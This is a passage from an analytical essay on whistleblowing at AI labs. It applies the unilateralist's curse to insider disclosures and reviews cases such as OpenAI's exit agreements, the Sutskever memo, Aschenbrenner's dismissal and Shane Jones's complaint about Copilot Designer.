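Nobody in the model has a personal stake, but at a lab the silent majority usually does. A second commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that most of the people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed. When they decided the papers should stay secret, they were partly judging themselves. An employee with millions of dollars in shares is in a similar position when she decides whether a failed test is worth mentioning.

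People in that position may be sincere. In their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. Society is better off if each boss acts on his own judgement than if they all defer to the group. In a footnote, they add that the bosses might sincerely believe they serve the common good, in which case a principle of conformity would help to keep the cartel together. Lab staff, though not criminals, may also believe that what protects the company protects everybody.

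The employer also has a stake in the decision it is judging. Bostrom and colleagues admit that following existing laws and customs may sometimes mean deferring to biased institutions. They also describe five nations that could each cool the planet alone, four of which agree to be bound by a vote. They suggest it might be unfair to let the fifth vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result. The same objection applies to a management that expects dissenting staff to accept the majority's view but would never let a staff majority stop a launch. Where the law protects reports to a regulator, an insider who makes one is also following the rule of deferring to existing institutions.

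Whistleblowers can also have bad motives. An employee who has just missed a promotion may like the idea of embarrassing the person who got it. The 2013 draft separates two ways self-interest leads to harmful actions. The action may be good for the person and bad for everyone else, or the person may overestimate even the private benefit. A grievance can therefore lead to harmful disclosures beyond those caused by honest misjudgement. It does not make a document false, so it matters most when others must rely on the insider's interpretation, for example of whether a manager concealed a result or merely forgot it.

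A person's sacrifices are some evidence of their motives. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to leave, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, so money can hardly have been his reason. But people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, as Lemoine did when he risked his job.

### What happens after the disclosure

A scientist who publishes the recipe for a dangerous virus decides for everyone that the world will have it. An insider who writes to a regulator decides much less, because the regulator can read the letter and do nothing.

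That second decision removes most of the curse. Suppose 25 fearless insiders can each report to a regulator who has the same error rate as any one of them and errs independently. A harmful complaint reaches the regulator 98.7% of the time, but the regulator wrongly acts on only 15.9% of those, so harm follows 15.7% of the time. Good complaints succeed 84.1% of the time. The result is almost the same as if one person decided, however many insiders there are. An unjustified complaint still takes up the lab's time and the regulator's attention, and a regulator who understands the technology less well than the insiders will more often act on bad complaints and reject good ones.

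Regulators can also be slow. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues mention British banks that sold customers unsuitable payment protection insurance on a huge scale before regulators stepped in, and a breast surgeon who performed unnecessary and damaging operations on more than 1,000 patients over 14 years. An insider who has reported a danger and heard nothing has a stronger reason to try someone else, but each new recipient is another chance that someone will wrongly believe the complaint.

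A leak to the press also depends on other people's decisions. In Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues' game, a reporter first decides whether to trust the source, the accused boss may try to suppress the story, and the public may then support the source, side with the boss or pay no attention. But a source whom one newspaper rejects can go to another, so publication depends on the most willing editor, and the curse applies to editors too. A source can also post documents online without going through an editor.

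Publicity is also hard to reverse. Bostrom and colleagues think that the curse is milder when people can undo an action, but that it still wastes effort and allows some harm before anyone notices. A newspaper can correct a false story about a lab's conduct, although some readers will never see the correction. Nobody can withdraw a published method for building a weapon. An insider who stays silent can usually speak later, so waiting has some value when she is unsure and no danger is close. It loses that value if the lab is about to release the system that worries her.

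### The curse of the veto

One person acting alone can also impose secrecy. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applied the model to cases where any one person can block something. A reviewer who blocks a post when any reviewer may do so is acting alone, just like an author who publishes a post that others think harmful. The more such reviewers there are, the more good posts they block. Davis wrote the essay because people seemed to be citing the curse to justify censorship that really protected some group's power.

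Suppose an engineer's warning has to pass through five managers to reach the board, and any of them can stop it. If each wrongly stops a good warning 15.9% of the time, it fails to arrive 57.8% of the time. That is the same as the chance that at least one of five researchers leaks a harmful file when each of them can. Managers who would look bad if the warning arrived will stop it more often.

A single executive can also skip a test or leave a result out of a report, and if nobody else finds out, nobody can correct the mistake. Giving one person the decision is among the remedies for the curse, and a company might say it has done this, but the remedy depends on that person's judgement. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch is a worse choice than someone picked by an arbitrary rule such as height. If only the engineers practise conformity, the most optimistic executive decides what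 the lab releases, and what the public hears about it is up to the most secretive one.

### When the curse is strong, weak or reversed

The table gives the results for 25 insiders when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Harmful disclosure (−1) takes effect | Good disclosure (+1) takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| All act on their own judgement | 98.7% | almost 100% |
| Half of the variation in errors is shared | about 69% | 99.9% |
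| One in ten of those in favour dares to act | 33.0% | 88.9% |
| One in fifty of those in favour dares to act | 7.6% | 34.6% |
| All underrate disclosure by 2 points | 3.3% | 98.7% |
| All act, but a regulator then decides | 15.7% | 84.1% |

The curse is strong in a case like this. An employee reads about a failed safety test in an internal channel with 400 members. He is angry about his last pay review, and he doesn't know that another team found a fault in the test and reran it successfully. He posts screenshots on social media. Hundreds of people could have done this, several of them know more than he does, and nobody can check the story before it spreads. The model probably understates the danger here, because it assumes his motives are good.

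The case against acting alone is weak if a researcher is one of three people who know that a report to a regulator omits two test runs, and the other two wrote it. She asks them why, gets no answer, and tells the regulator. Only three people could have disclosed the omission, and two of them had a reason to say nothing. If she is wrong, the regulator asks the lab for an explanation and closes the file.

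In cases between these, an insider has to look at the particular harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also recommends this, and argues that people who favour inaction should name specific dangers instead of appealing to a general rule. It argues that where real caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, the dangers are already well known. A commenter replied that technology increasingly has irreversible global effects, so good results from past unilateral acts are a poor guide to future ones. This disagreement matters much more for a leaked training method than for a leaked email about a missed test.

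The curse reverses when many people can each stop a warning and nearly all of them would suffer if it got out. The principle of conformity then calls for more disclosure, because Bostrom and colleagues define it as a remedy for too few good initiatives as well as too many bad ones, and apply it to people who can block an action as well as those who can take one. Under the principle, a manager who is the only person who wants to stop a warning should let it through.

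## Why insiders stay silent

In the example with 25 insiders, the outcome depended mostly on what share of those who favoured a disclosure dared to make it. Nobody has measured that share at an AI lab, but contracts are one of the things that lower it. The public has known how one lab's contracts worked since May 2024, when the news site Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

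OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a separation agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause and a general release, in which they gave up legal claims against the company. The exit documents warned that OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused to sign.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who saw the agreement, as writing that departing employees would violate it by even acknowledging that it existed. So when a researcher left and said nothing, colleagues still at the company could not tell whether he had no complaint or had promised not to make one.

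OpenAI gave some departing employees seven days to sign and resisted when at least two of them asked for more time, according to Business Insider. That is little time to find a lawyer who understands an unusual equity contract. The threat to their equity could also deter them without being very credible. If a departing employee with $2 million in equity thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of losing it, publishing a critical essay has an expected cost to her of $200,000, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

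Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. TIME reported that he left because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly if it built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do economically valuable work better than people. He risked his shares by refusing to sign the agreement, but this left him free to tell people that it existed, which nobody who had signed could safely do.

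William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned two months earlier, signed the agreement to keep the right to sell his equity. He talked to TIME in June anyway. By then OpenAI had told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but he still thought he could lose access to equity worth millions over the interview. Former staff cannot easily rely on a promise like that while the company has a say in whether they can sell.

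### What the company changed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the clawback provision should not have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Vox then published a second story, based on hundreds of leaked documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed some of the papers that contained the clawback provisions. Kwon apologised to staff and said that his team had noticed the language about a month earlier. Business Insider reported that the language had been standard since 2019.

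Executives sign standard forms without reading them, so the signatures do not prove that Altman knew. But the clause stayed in place for about five years at a company full of people it affected, and OpenAI dropped it within a week of press coverage. Whoever gave Vox the documents was, strictly speaking, leaking, but the papers revealed how OpenAI treated its staff and would not have helped a rival build anything.

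On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees from the agreements. Outsiders could not easily check who was still bound, because those people might be forbidden to say so. According to The Information, the condition that tied equity to silence has since been removed.

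A second dispute followed in July 2024, over whether staff could talk to the government. Lawyers for OpenAI insiders wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investor-protection law, arguing that the company's agreements broke securities law, including the SEC's rule against contracts that impede reports to it, according to Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such reports, and in October it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

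The July allegation was in one respect more serious than the May one, because it concerned reports to officials. The unilateralist's curse hardly applies to such reports.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came out between the two disputes. Eleven of its signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed under their own names, but all four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

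The signatories wanted labs to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk, and to create an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted a culture of open criticism, and a commitment not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed. The last demand is narrower than the letter's title suggests, because it covers going public only as a last resort, and the signatories accepted that labs could protect their trade secrets.

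Platformer found the accompanying allegations thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint to the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Non-disparagement clauses cannot explain the lack of detail from most of the former staff, because OpenAI had released them from those clauses by then. The signatories' broader confidentiality agreements might explain it, since they covered the evidence a detailed allegation would need. That explanation is hard to test, because people who knew nothing alarming would also have written a vague letter.

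### What confidentiality protects

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to the letter in a post on X that TIME quotes. He wrote that safety work at the company depended on trust, because colleagues had to know that the safety staff would "keep their confidences". A team that is about to launch a product has to show its failures to the people who review it. If it expects those failures to reach a newspaper, it may write less down or invite the reviewers later, which could leave them less informed.

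TIME answered that the argument relies on the company's leaders behaving responsibly once they hear about a problem. If they ignore the reviewers, keeping confidences protects only the decision to ignore them. Achiam's point is also much stronger against leaks to the press than against reports to a board or a regulator, which can keep the details private. It is hardest to apply to talks with outside evaluators. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. A colleague who read about the dispute might well decide to tell evaluators less than the job allows.

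The other main argument concerns trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one well-informed employee. Labs would then have less reason to invest in research their competitors could soon copy. Such a law might also protect someone who published details that helped criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous capability.

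These are good reasons for a nondisclosure agreement with an exception for reports of danger. They do not justify a non-disparagement clause, which protects no secrets, or a ban on mentioning that the agreement exists. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections because of the risk to trade secrets. They may object to particular wording. Anthropic openly supported SB 53, a 2025 California law that protects some AI whistleblowers, and no individual AI company overtly opposed it, according to Transformer. Anthropic had supported an earlier, broader bill but criticised its whistleblower provisions.

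### Other labs, and what still binds people in 2026

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had started removing them that June, and would not enforce old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had left it unclear whether people could say they had signed. The pressure to sign was weaker than at OpenAI, because someone who refuses a severance agreement loses extra money rather than pay already earned, but the clauses had much the same effect on what the public could hear from those who signed.

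Google employees signed a lifetime non-disparagement agreement, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts and criticised it publicly despite the agreement. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different". In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the agreement against people who criticised it after leaving. The promise does not cover current employees, and it does not remove the agreement from anyone's contract.

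Meta has gone further and used its contract against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy. After she published a book criticizing the company, Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting the book. Transformer reported that the restrictions still applied in late 2025, when she appeared on stage in London and mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook. She had not worked on AI, but Meta's AI staff can see what happened to her.

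Less is known about the smaller labs. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked whether their whistleblowing policies were public, OpenAI supplied links. Elon Musk's xAI replied that its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees", and the Chinese company Zhipu AI preferred not to answer. One unnamed company sent a cease-and-desist letter to the organisers of a campaign for published policies, according to The Information.

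By late 2026, OpenAI had dropped its threat to vested equity, Anthropic had disowned its non-disparagement terms, and Google had suspended part of its own. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain and are the harder obstacle for anyone who wants to show evidence. The Institute for Law & AI notes that American courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against legitimate whistleblowers. But an employee cannot know in advance whether a court will do so in her case, and she may have to pay a lawyer to find out.

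### What lab staff know about reporting

Even a good reporting policy can't help people who have never heard of it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports worried insiders, surveyed lab staff in 2025. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the method in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI recorded no names. It created a separate survey link for each company, shared the links through its contacts, and later added a public call for responses.

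Koch reported that 55% of respondents did not know about the internal whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. Most had received no training. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it. One respondent thought using the official channels was more likely to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" than outright dismissal.

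The survey reached people through a whistleblowing charity's network, which makes the figures hard to generalise. They are probably more interested in whistleblowing than their colleagues, so the typical employee may know even less about the policies. But people with a grievance are more likely to answer, which would exaggerate the distrust. AIWI also campaigns for labs to publish their policies, and a finding of low awareness helps its case.

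About half of the respondents had little confidence that they could tell a serious concern from a minor one. One worried about turning a small issue into a major crisis. These people already partly follow the principle of conformity, without having read about it. An outside expert could help them judge the evidence better, whereas advice to be more cautious would mostly add to their doubts.

Not knowing the rules can decide what happens to someone who speaks up. Koch described a Google researcher who raised concerns about research misconduct internally and lost his job. Some of his emails happened to contain the word "fraud", which helped him claim legal protection as a whistleblower, and he eventually reached a settlement. At another lab, which Koch did not name, staff were unsure whether they were allowed to take a concern to the board.

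Poor awareness is common in other industries too. In a 2023 survey by the law firm Freshfields, only 47% of respondents thought the average employee at their organisation would know it had a whistleblowing policy. The question differs from AIWI's, but the answers suggest that labs are not unusually bad. Transparency International's *Promotion, communication and training* cites a survey in which people who had reported wrongdoing were significantly more likely to know their organisation's procedures than people who had not. Training may encourage reports, or people who have decided to report may look up the rules.

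A much-quoted poll from October 2026 is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Among the reasons, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so an engineer who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count towards the 82%. A marketing agency ran the poll, and the "AI workers" surveyed did not necessarily work at the companies that build the most capable models.

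AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To keep out impostors, it includes trivial questions that only insiders could answer and checks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the form. The pattern check is awkward for a survey that promises to collect no metadata, and it shows how hard it is to verify insiders without frightening them.

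### How much the cost of retaliation matters

People report wrongdoing less often than they say they would. Outten & Golden, an American law firm that represents employees, cites survey data in which nine in ten employees said they would be willing to report misconduct, but half of those who had witnessed it stayed silent. Of those who stayed silent, 52% doubted that their employer would act. Fear of retaliation is therefore only part of the explanation, and removing it would not make everyone speak up.

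A better test is whether people report more when retaliation costs them less. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tests this using unemployment benefits, which American states set themselves and raise at different times. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly for workers without changing how dangerous their workplace is. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees made more complaints about individual sites to the federal workplace-safety agency when benefits became more generous. Some workers had evidently known about hazards and kept quiet because they could not afford to lose their jobs.

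The finding probably holds for AI labs, but with a smaller effect. California's maximum unemployment benefit has long been $450 a week for 26 weeks, or $11,700 in all, which is less than 1% of the average stock pay at OpenAI in 2025. The benefit would make little difference to a lab employee who loses unvested shares. To feel safe, they would need protection worth about as much as the shares. Highly paid researchers can also find new jobs more easily than most workers, unless they are right to fear being blacklisted.

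Insiders who speak anonymously keep their jobs and shares if nobody identifies them, but they cannot easily answer questions or defend their account when the company disputes it. AIWI has documented 16 cases of AI insiders raising concerns anonymously and 6 under their own names. In the most recent year, the anonymous cases far outnumbered the named ones.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He thought the safety testing was inadequate and took his concerns to the board. OpenAI dismissed him from the testing programme. He told Koch that he had it relatively easy because he held no equity and his income did not depend on the company.

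## Disclosures about lab conduct and what followed

In 2023, about a year after Labenz's warning, OpenAI's board received a more serious complaint from Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director. He sent the board's independent members a 52-page memo that accused Sam Altman of lying and of setting his executives against each other. Outsiders know more about this disclosure than about most others at AI labs because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in 2024 and his lawyers questioned many of the people involved under oath.

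### The evidence against Altman

In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had seen no chance of it until departures from the board left Altman without a friendly majority. He took his concerns to three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

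This was an internal report to people with the authority to act. No director could dismiss Altman alone, and four of the six voted to do it. Some of them had evidence of their own. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. She said in 2024 that Altman could always explain such incidents away, and that the directors took years to conclude that they could not believe him (Fortune, 2024). Each incident looked minor until several people compared notes. Comparing notes is the first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues suggest for the unilateralist's curse.

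The memo drew on fewer sources than its length suggested. Most or all of the screenshots came from one person, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted in the deposition that he had not checked her account with the other executives it named, because it "didn't occur" to him. One section accused Altman of misrepresenting a colleague's opinion about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by an internal safety board. Sutskever said he had thought at the time that he knew the facts, but had only heard them second-hand. A director who read the memo and then talked to Murati might have believed two witnesses agreed when there was only one.

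Murati has since given her account first-hand, in video testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati's testimony makes the claim better supported than it was in 2023, but it is still one executive's word against another's.

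The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and said publicly only that he had not been consistently candid with the board. The vast majority of employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Platformer pointed out that they stood to lose a great deal of money if the company collapsed. Sutskever had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. He later testified that he signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati signed it too. Altman was back within five days, and most of the old board left.

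The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the old board had acted within its discretion and had described its reasons accurately, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they removed him because of a loss of trust, not concern about product safety. OODA Loop (2024) noted that OpenAI kept the full report private. The summary does not address whether Altman had lied in any of the incidents in the memo. OpenAI also created an anonymous whistleblower hotline for staff and contractors.

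The trial didn't settle the question either. Musk owns a competing AI company and wanted Altman removed. His lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury decided in under two hours that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026) and never ruled on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026).

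Sutskever had as strong an incentive as anyone to keep quiet, since his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion when he testified, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His account was probably accurate in outline, but it failed to achieve its aim. The directors could have asked the named executives for their versions, which would have shown them how strong the evidence was and how staff were likely to react. They also kept the evidence from the employees, who ended up deciding the outcome.

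### Security at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its research secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that colleagues and managers who read the memo mostly called it helpful. A few weeks after he shared it with them, OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

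According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Aschenbrenner said that the directors then pressed management about security, and that management was very unhappy with him. Human resources gave him a formal warning. It also told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive, according to *OpenAI #8*, thezvi's newsletter summarising the interview.

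OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, a month after it announced the hotline, citing a different disclosure. He had sent some outside researchers a document about safety and security measures. He says that he had removed sensitive material from it and that staff often shared such documents at the time. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, and he replied that the company had already published a similar timeline. Woo and Palazzolo, who first reported his dismissal in The Information, could not establish what he had allegedly leaked.

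He says OpenAI told him that he was being fired, rather than warned again, because of the security memo. A company spokeswoman denied this to the *New York Times* in July 2024, saying that his concerns had not led to his departure and that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. The two accounts conflict unless they refer to different incidents. He also says a lawyer had asked him whether his team was loyal to the company and what he had done during the board crisis, when he was one of the few employees who did not sign the letter supporting Altman. If that is right, doubts about his loyalty may have been a third motive, besides the memo and the document.

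The memo was an internal report by any definition. The document is harder to classify, because it was a leak only if staff needed permission to share such things, which depends on what OpenAI normally allowed. Fortune (2025) reported that after his dismissal he went on to run a $1.5 billion hedge fund, but few dismissed employees could count on such a recovery.

There is more evidence about whether he was right. The *New York Times* reported in the same July article that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that executives told staff and the board but not the public. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

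Hundreds of people could therefore have noticed the problem, and almost none of them warned the public. Their silence may not mean that the weakness was unimportant, because engineers who don't intend to steal a model may never test whether they could. Saunders and Aschenbrenner had worked on the same team, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two strangers. Saunders told senators what they needed to know without giving a thief much help, because he described the weaknesses in the past tense and left out technical detail.

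He also warned the senators that OpenAI's new model, o1, could give experts some help in reproducing a known biological threat. Anyone could check this, because OpenAI had published the finding the week before. His forecast that artificial general intelligence might arrive within three years was an opinion, and his inside knowledge gave it only limited extra weight.

Toner testified at the same hearing that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her how fragile a company's internal safeguards are when money is at stake, and she urged senators to regulate. The three other directors who had voted with her had seen much the same events. One of them, Sutskever, had by then changed his vote. He said he did so to save the company, not because he had come to trust Altman.

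Congress passed no AI whistleblower law that year. The day before the hearing, OpenAI announced that Altman would leave its safety and security committee. Saunders had complained to TIME in June that Altman insisted on sitting on every body that could oversee him, including that committee. The complaint was accurate at the time, but it is unclear how much it influenced the change.

### Microsoft's image generator

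In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, reported that he had found a way around the safety filters of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's publicly available image generator, Copilot Designer. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. When he got no satisfactory answer, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, and took it down after Microsoft's lawyers told him to. He wrote to members of Congress in January 2024, and to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board in March. He objected that the tool produced violent and sexualised pictures while app stores listed it as suitable for everyone.

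CNBC's reporters confirmed the claim about the pictures by reproducing similar images, and Microsoft blocked some of the prompts within days. OpenAI disputes the claim about the filters, saying it investigated his technique and found that it did not bypass its safety systems. AIWI credits his escalation with safety updates and "a public acknowledgement from OpenAI", but the acknowledgement included that denial.

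Millions of users could have seen what Jones saw in the product, but they could not have known that Microsoft had heard about the problem months earlier and kept the tool on sale. That was the only part of his complaint that required an insider, and his emails could prove it. At each step he also left the decision to someone else, and a mistake would have done little harm, since Microsoft could have shown a regulator that the filters worked. Microsoft never withdrew the product, and Jones kept his job.

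### Copyrighted training data

Suchir Balaji spent almost four years at OpenAI and helped collect the internet text that the company used to train GPT-4. He left in August 2024 and told the *New York Times* in October that he believed the company had broken copyright law. He said that people who believed what he believed had to leave, and he did not describe a long attempt to change the practice from within.

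Much of what he disclosed was already known. OpenAI did not deny that it trained on copyrighted material from the internet, and the *Times* itself had sued it over this in December 2023. Balaji added a legal and economic argument, which he published on his website. American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", and one of the tests is whether the copy harms the market for the original. Balaji argued that chatbots cause this harm by answering questions that people would otherwise have taken to the websites the chatbots were trained on. He pointed to a fall in visits to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, after ChatGPT came out.

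OpenAI replied that it trained on publicly available data in ways protected by fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on similar claims against other companies. One held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that its library of pirated copies was not. The other ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence. He also said that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, largely because of the market harm Balaji had described. So Balaji's facts were accurate, and judges have found his legal argument plausible without fully adopting it.

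Many colleagues had helped to gather the data and apparently thought the practice was acceptable. Their silence is weak evidence that it was legal, since most were not lawyers and all could expect someone else to sue. The *Times* was already suing, so Balaji could have left the issue to the judges, but a witness who had worked on the data might have helped them. In November 2024, lawyers for the *Times* named him in a filing as someone who might have relevant documents. He died eight days later. The San Francisco medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute.

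### The former employees' brief

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's case to let them file a brief arguing that the company was abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that could have ended its nonprofit's control over the business. The group included Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Sina's *OpenAI前员工怒批奥尔特曼满口谎言！12人要求追随马斯克参与诉讼* (2026) contains a Chinese news report from the week of the request.

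The twelve former employees said in their brief that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people who might otherwise have gone elsewhere, and that Altman had told staff at a 2020 meeting that this control was essential for putting safety ahead of profit. Hundreds of colleagues had heard the same assurances and could have contradicted the brief if it was wrong. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a sworn statement that Altman had lied to staff about the exit agreements. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a rival, so OpenAI could easily answer him by pointing to his employer, but it could not answer the other eleven that way.

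OpenAI answered that the nonprofit would remain. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It completed a modified conversion that October, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes. The twelve had asked for roughly this outcome, but so had other campaigners, and the attorneys general had the power to block the deal. The jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI had legally promised its founders to remain a nonprofit.

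Of the disclosures here, this one is the hardest to criticize as unilateral. Twelve people compared their recollections, signed their names, and made their case to a judge who was free to ignore it. They also revealed no secrets that a competitor could use.

### Comparing the named cases

AIWI, the Berlin nonprofit that surveyed lab staff, has tried to draw general conclusions from cases like these. It looked at more than 70 cases and by March 2026 had published studies of six involving named people. Two of the studies cover Jones and Kokotajlo, and AIWI combines Kokotajlo's case with the open letter of June 2024. The others cover Frances Haugen, who took internal documents from Facebook; Jack Poulson, who fell out with Google over a censored search engine; Timnit Gebru, who fell out with Google over a research paper; and Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla.

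According to AIWI, all six cases affected the company involved, and two influenced legislation. It found mixed consequences for the people involved. Three founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the same employer. Krupski won two court cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remains unemployed.

A success rate of 100% should make readers suspicious. AIWI counts increased public scrutiny as an impact, and any case famous enough for it to find has already drawn some scrutiny. In an invented example, 100 insiders make a disclosure and only 10 achieve anything. If outsiders hear about nine of those 10 but only five of the other 90, someone collecting cases will find 14 and calculate a success rate of 64%, when the true rate is 10%. Real collections are clearly much less likely to include a complaint that a manager quietly ignored than one that led to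 a Senate hearing. Six cases would be too few even if AIWI had drawn them at random, because a true success rate of 61% would still produce six successes about one time in 20.

It is also hard to tell what the disclosures caused. In its summary, AIWI credits Haugen with significantly influencing the introduction of the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. But the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government published a draft of the Online Safety Act in May 2021, months before her documents began to appear in the press that September. She may well have affected the final wording. AIWI is also inconsistent about whether people used internal channels first. It says in its announcement that they did in all six cases, but its own case list shows Haugen and the open letter going straight to outsiders.

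AIWI is a campaigning body with an interest in the answer. It connects insiders with lawyers and asks readers to share the case studies with people inside labs. It invited the whistleblowers to review their own stories but did not contact any of the companies. It discloses all this and warns that the effectiveness of the changes is uncertain. The studies can help an insider learn what could happen to her, but not how likely any of it is.

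*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is an academic point of comparison that covers cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Its wider range makes it better for studying why people come forward and how the process unfolds. It has the same problem with success rates, because it can include only cases that somebody recorded.

AIWI's six do not include Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who thought a chatbot was sentient, although he also went public under his own name. He would count as a success by AIWI's measure, because he brought Google a great deal of public scrutiny. The measure does not distinguish mistaken disclosures from accurate ones, so it cannot help an insider judge which kind she is about to make.

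## Resignations, anonymous staff accounts and the OpenAI dismissals

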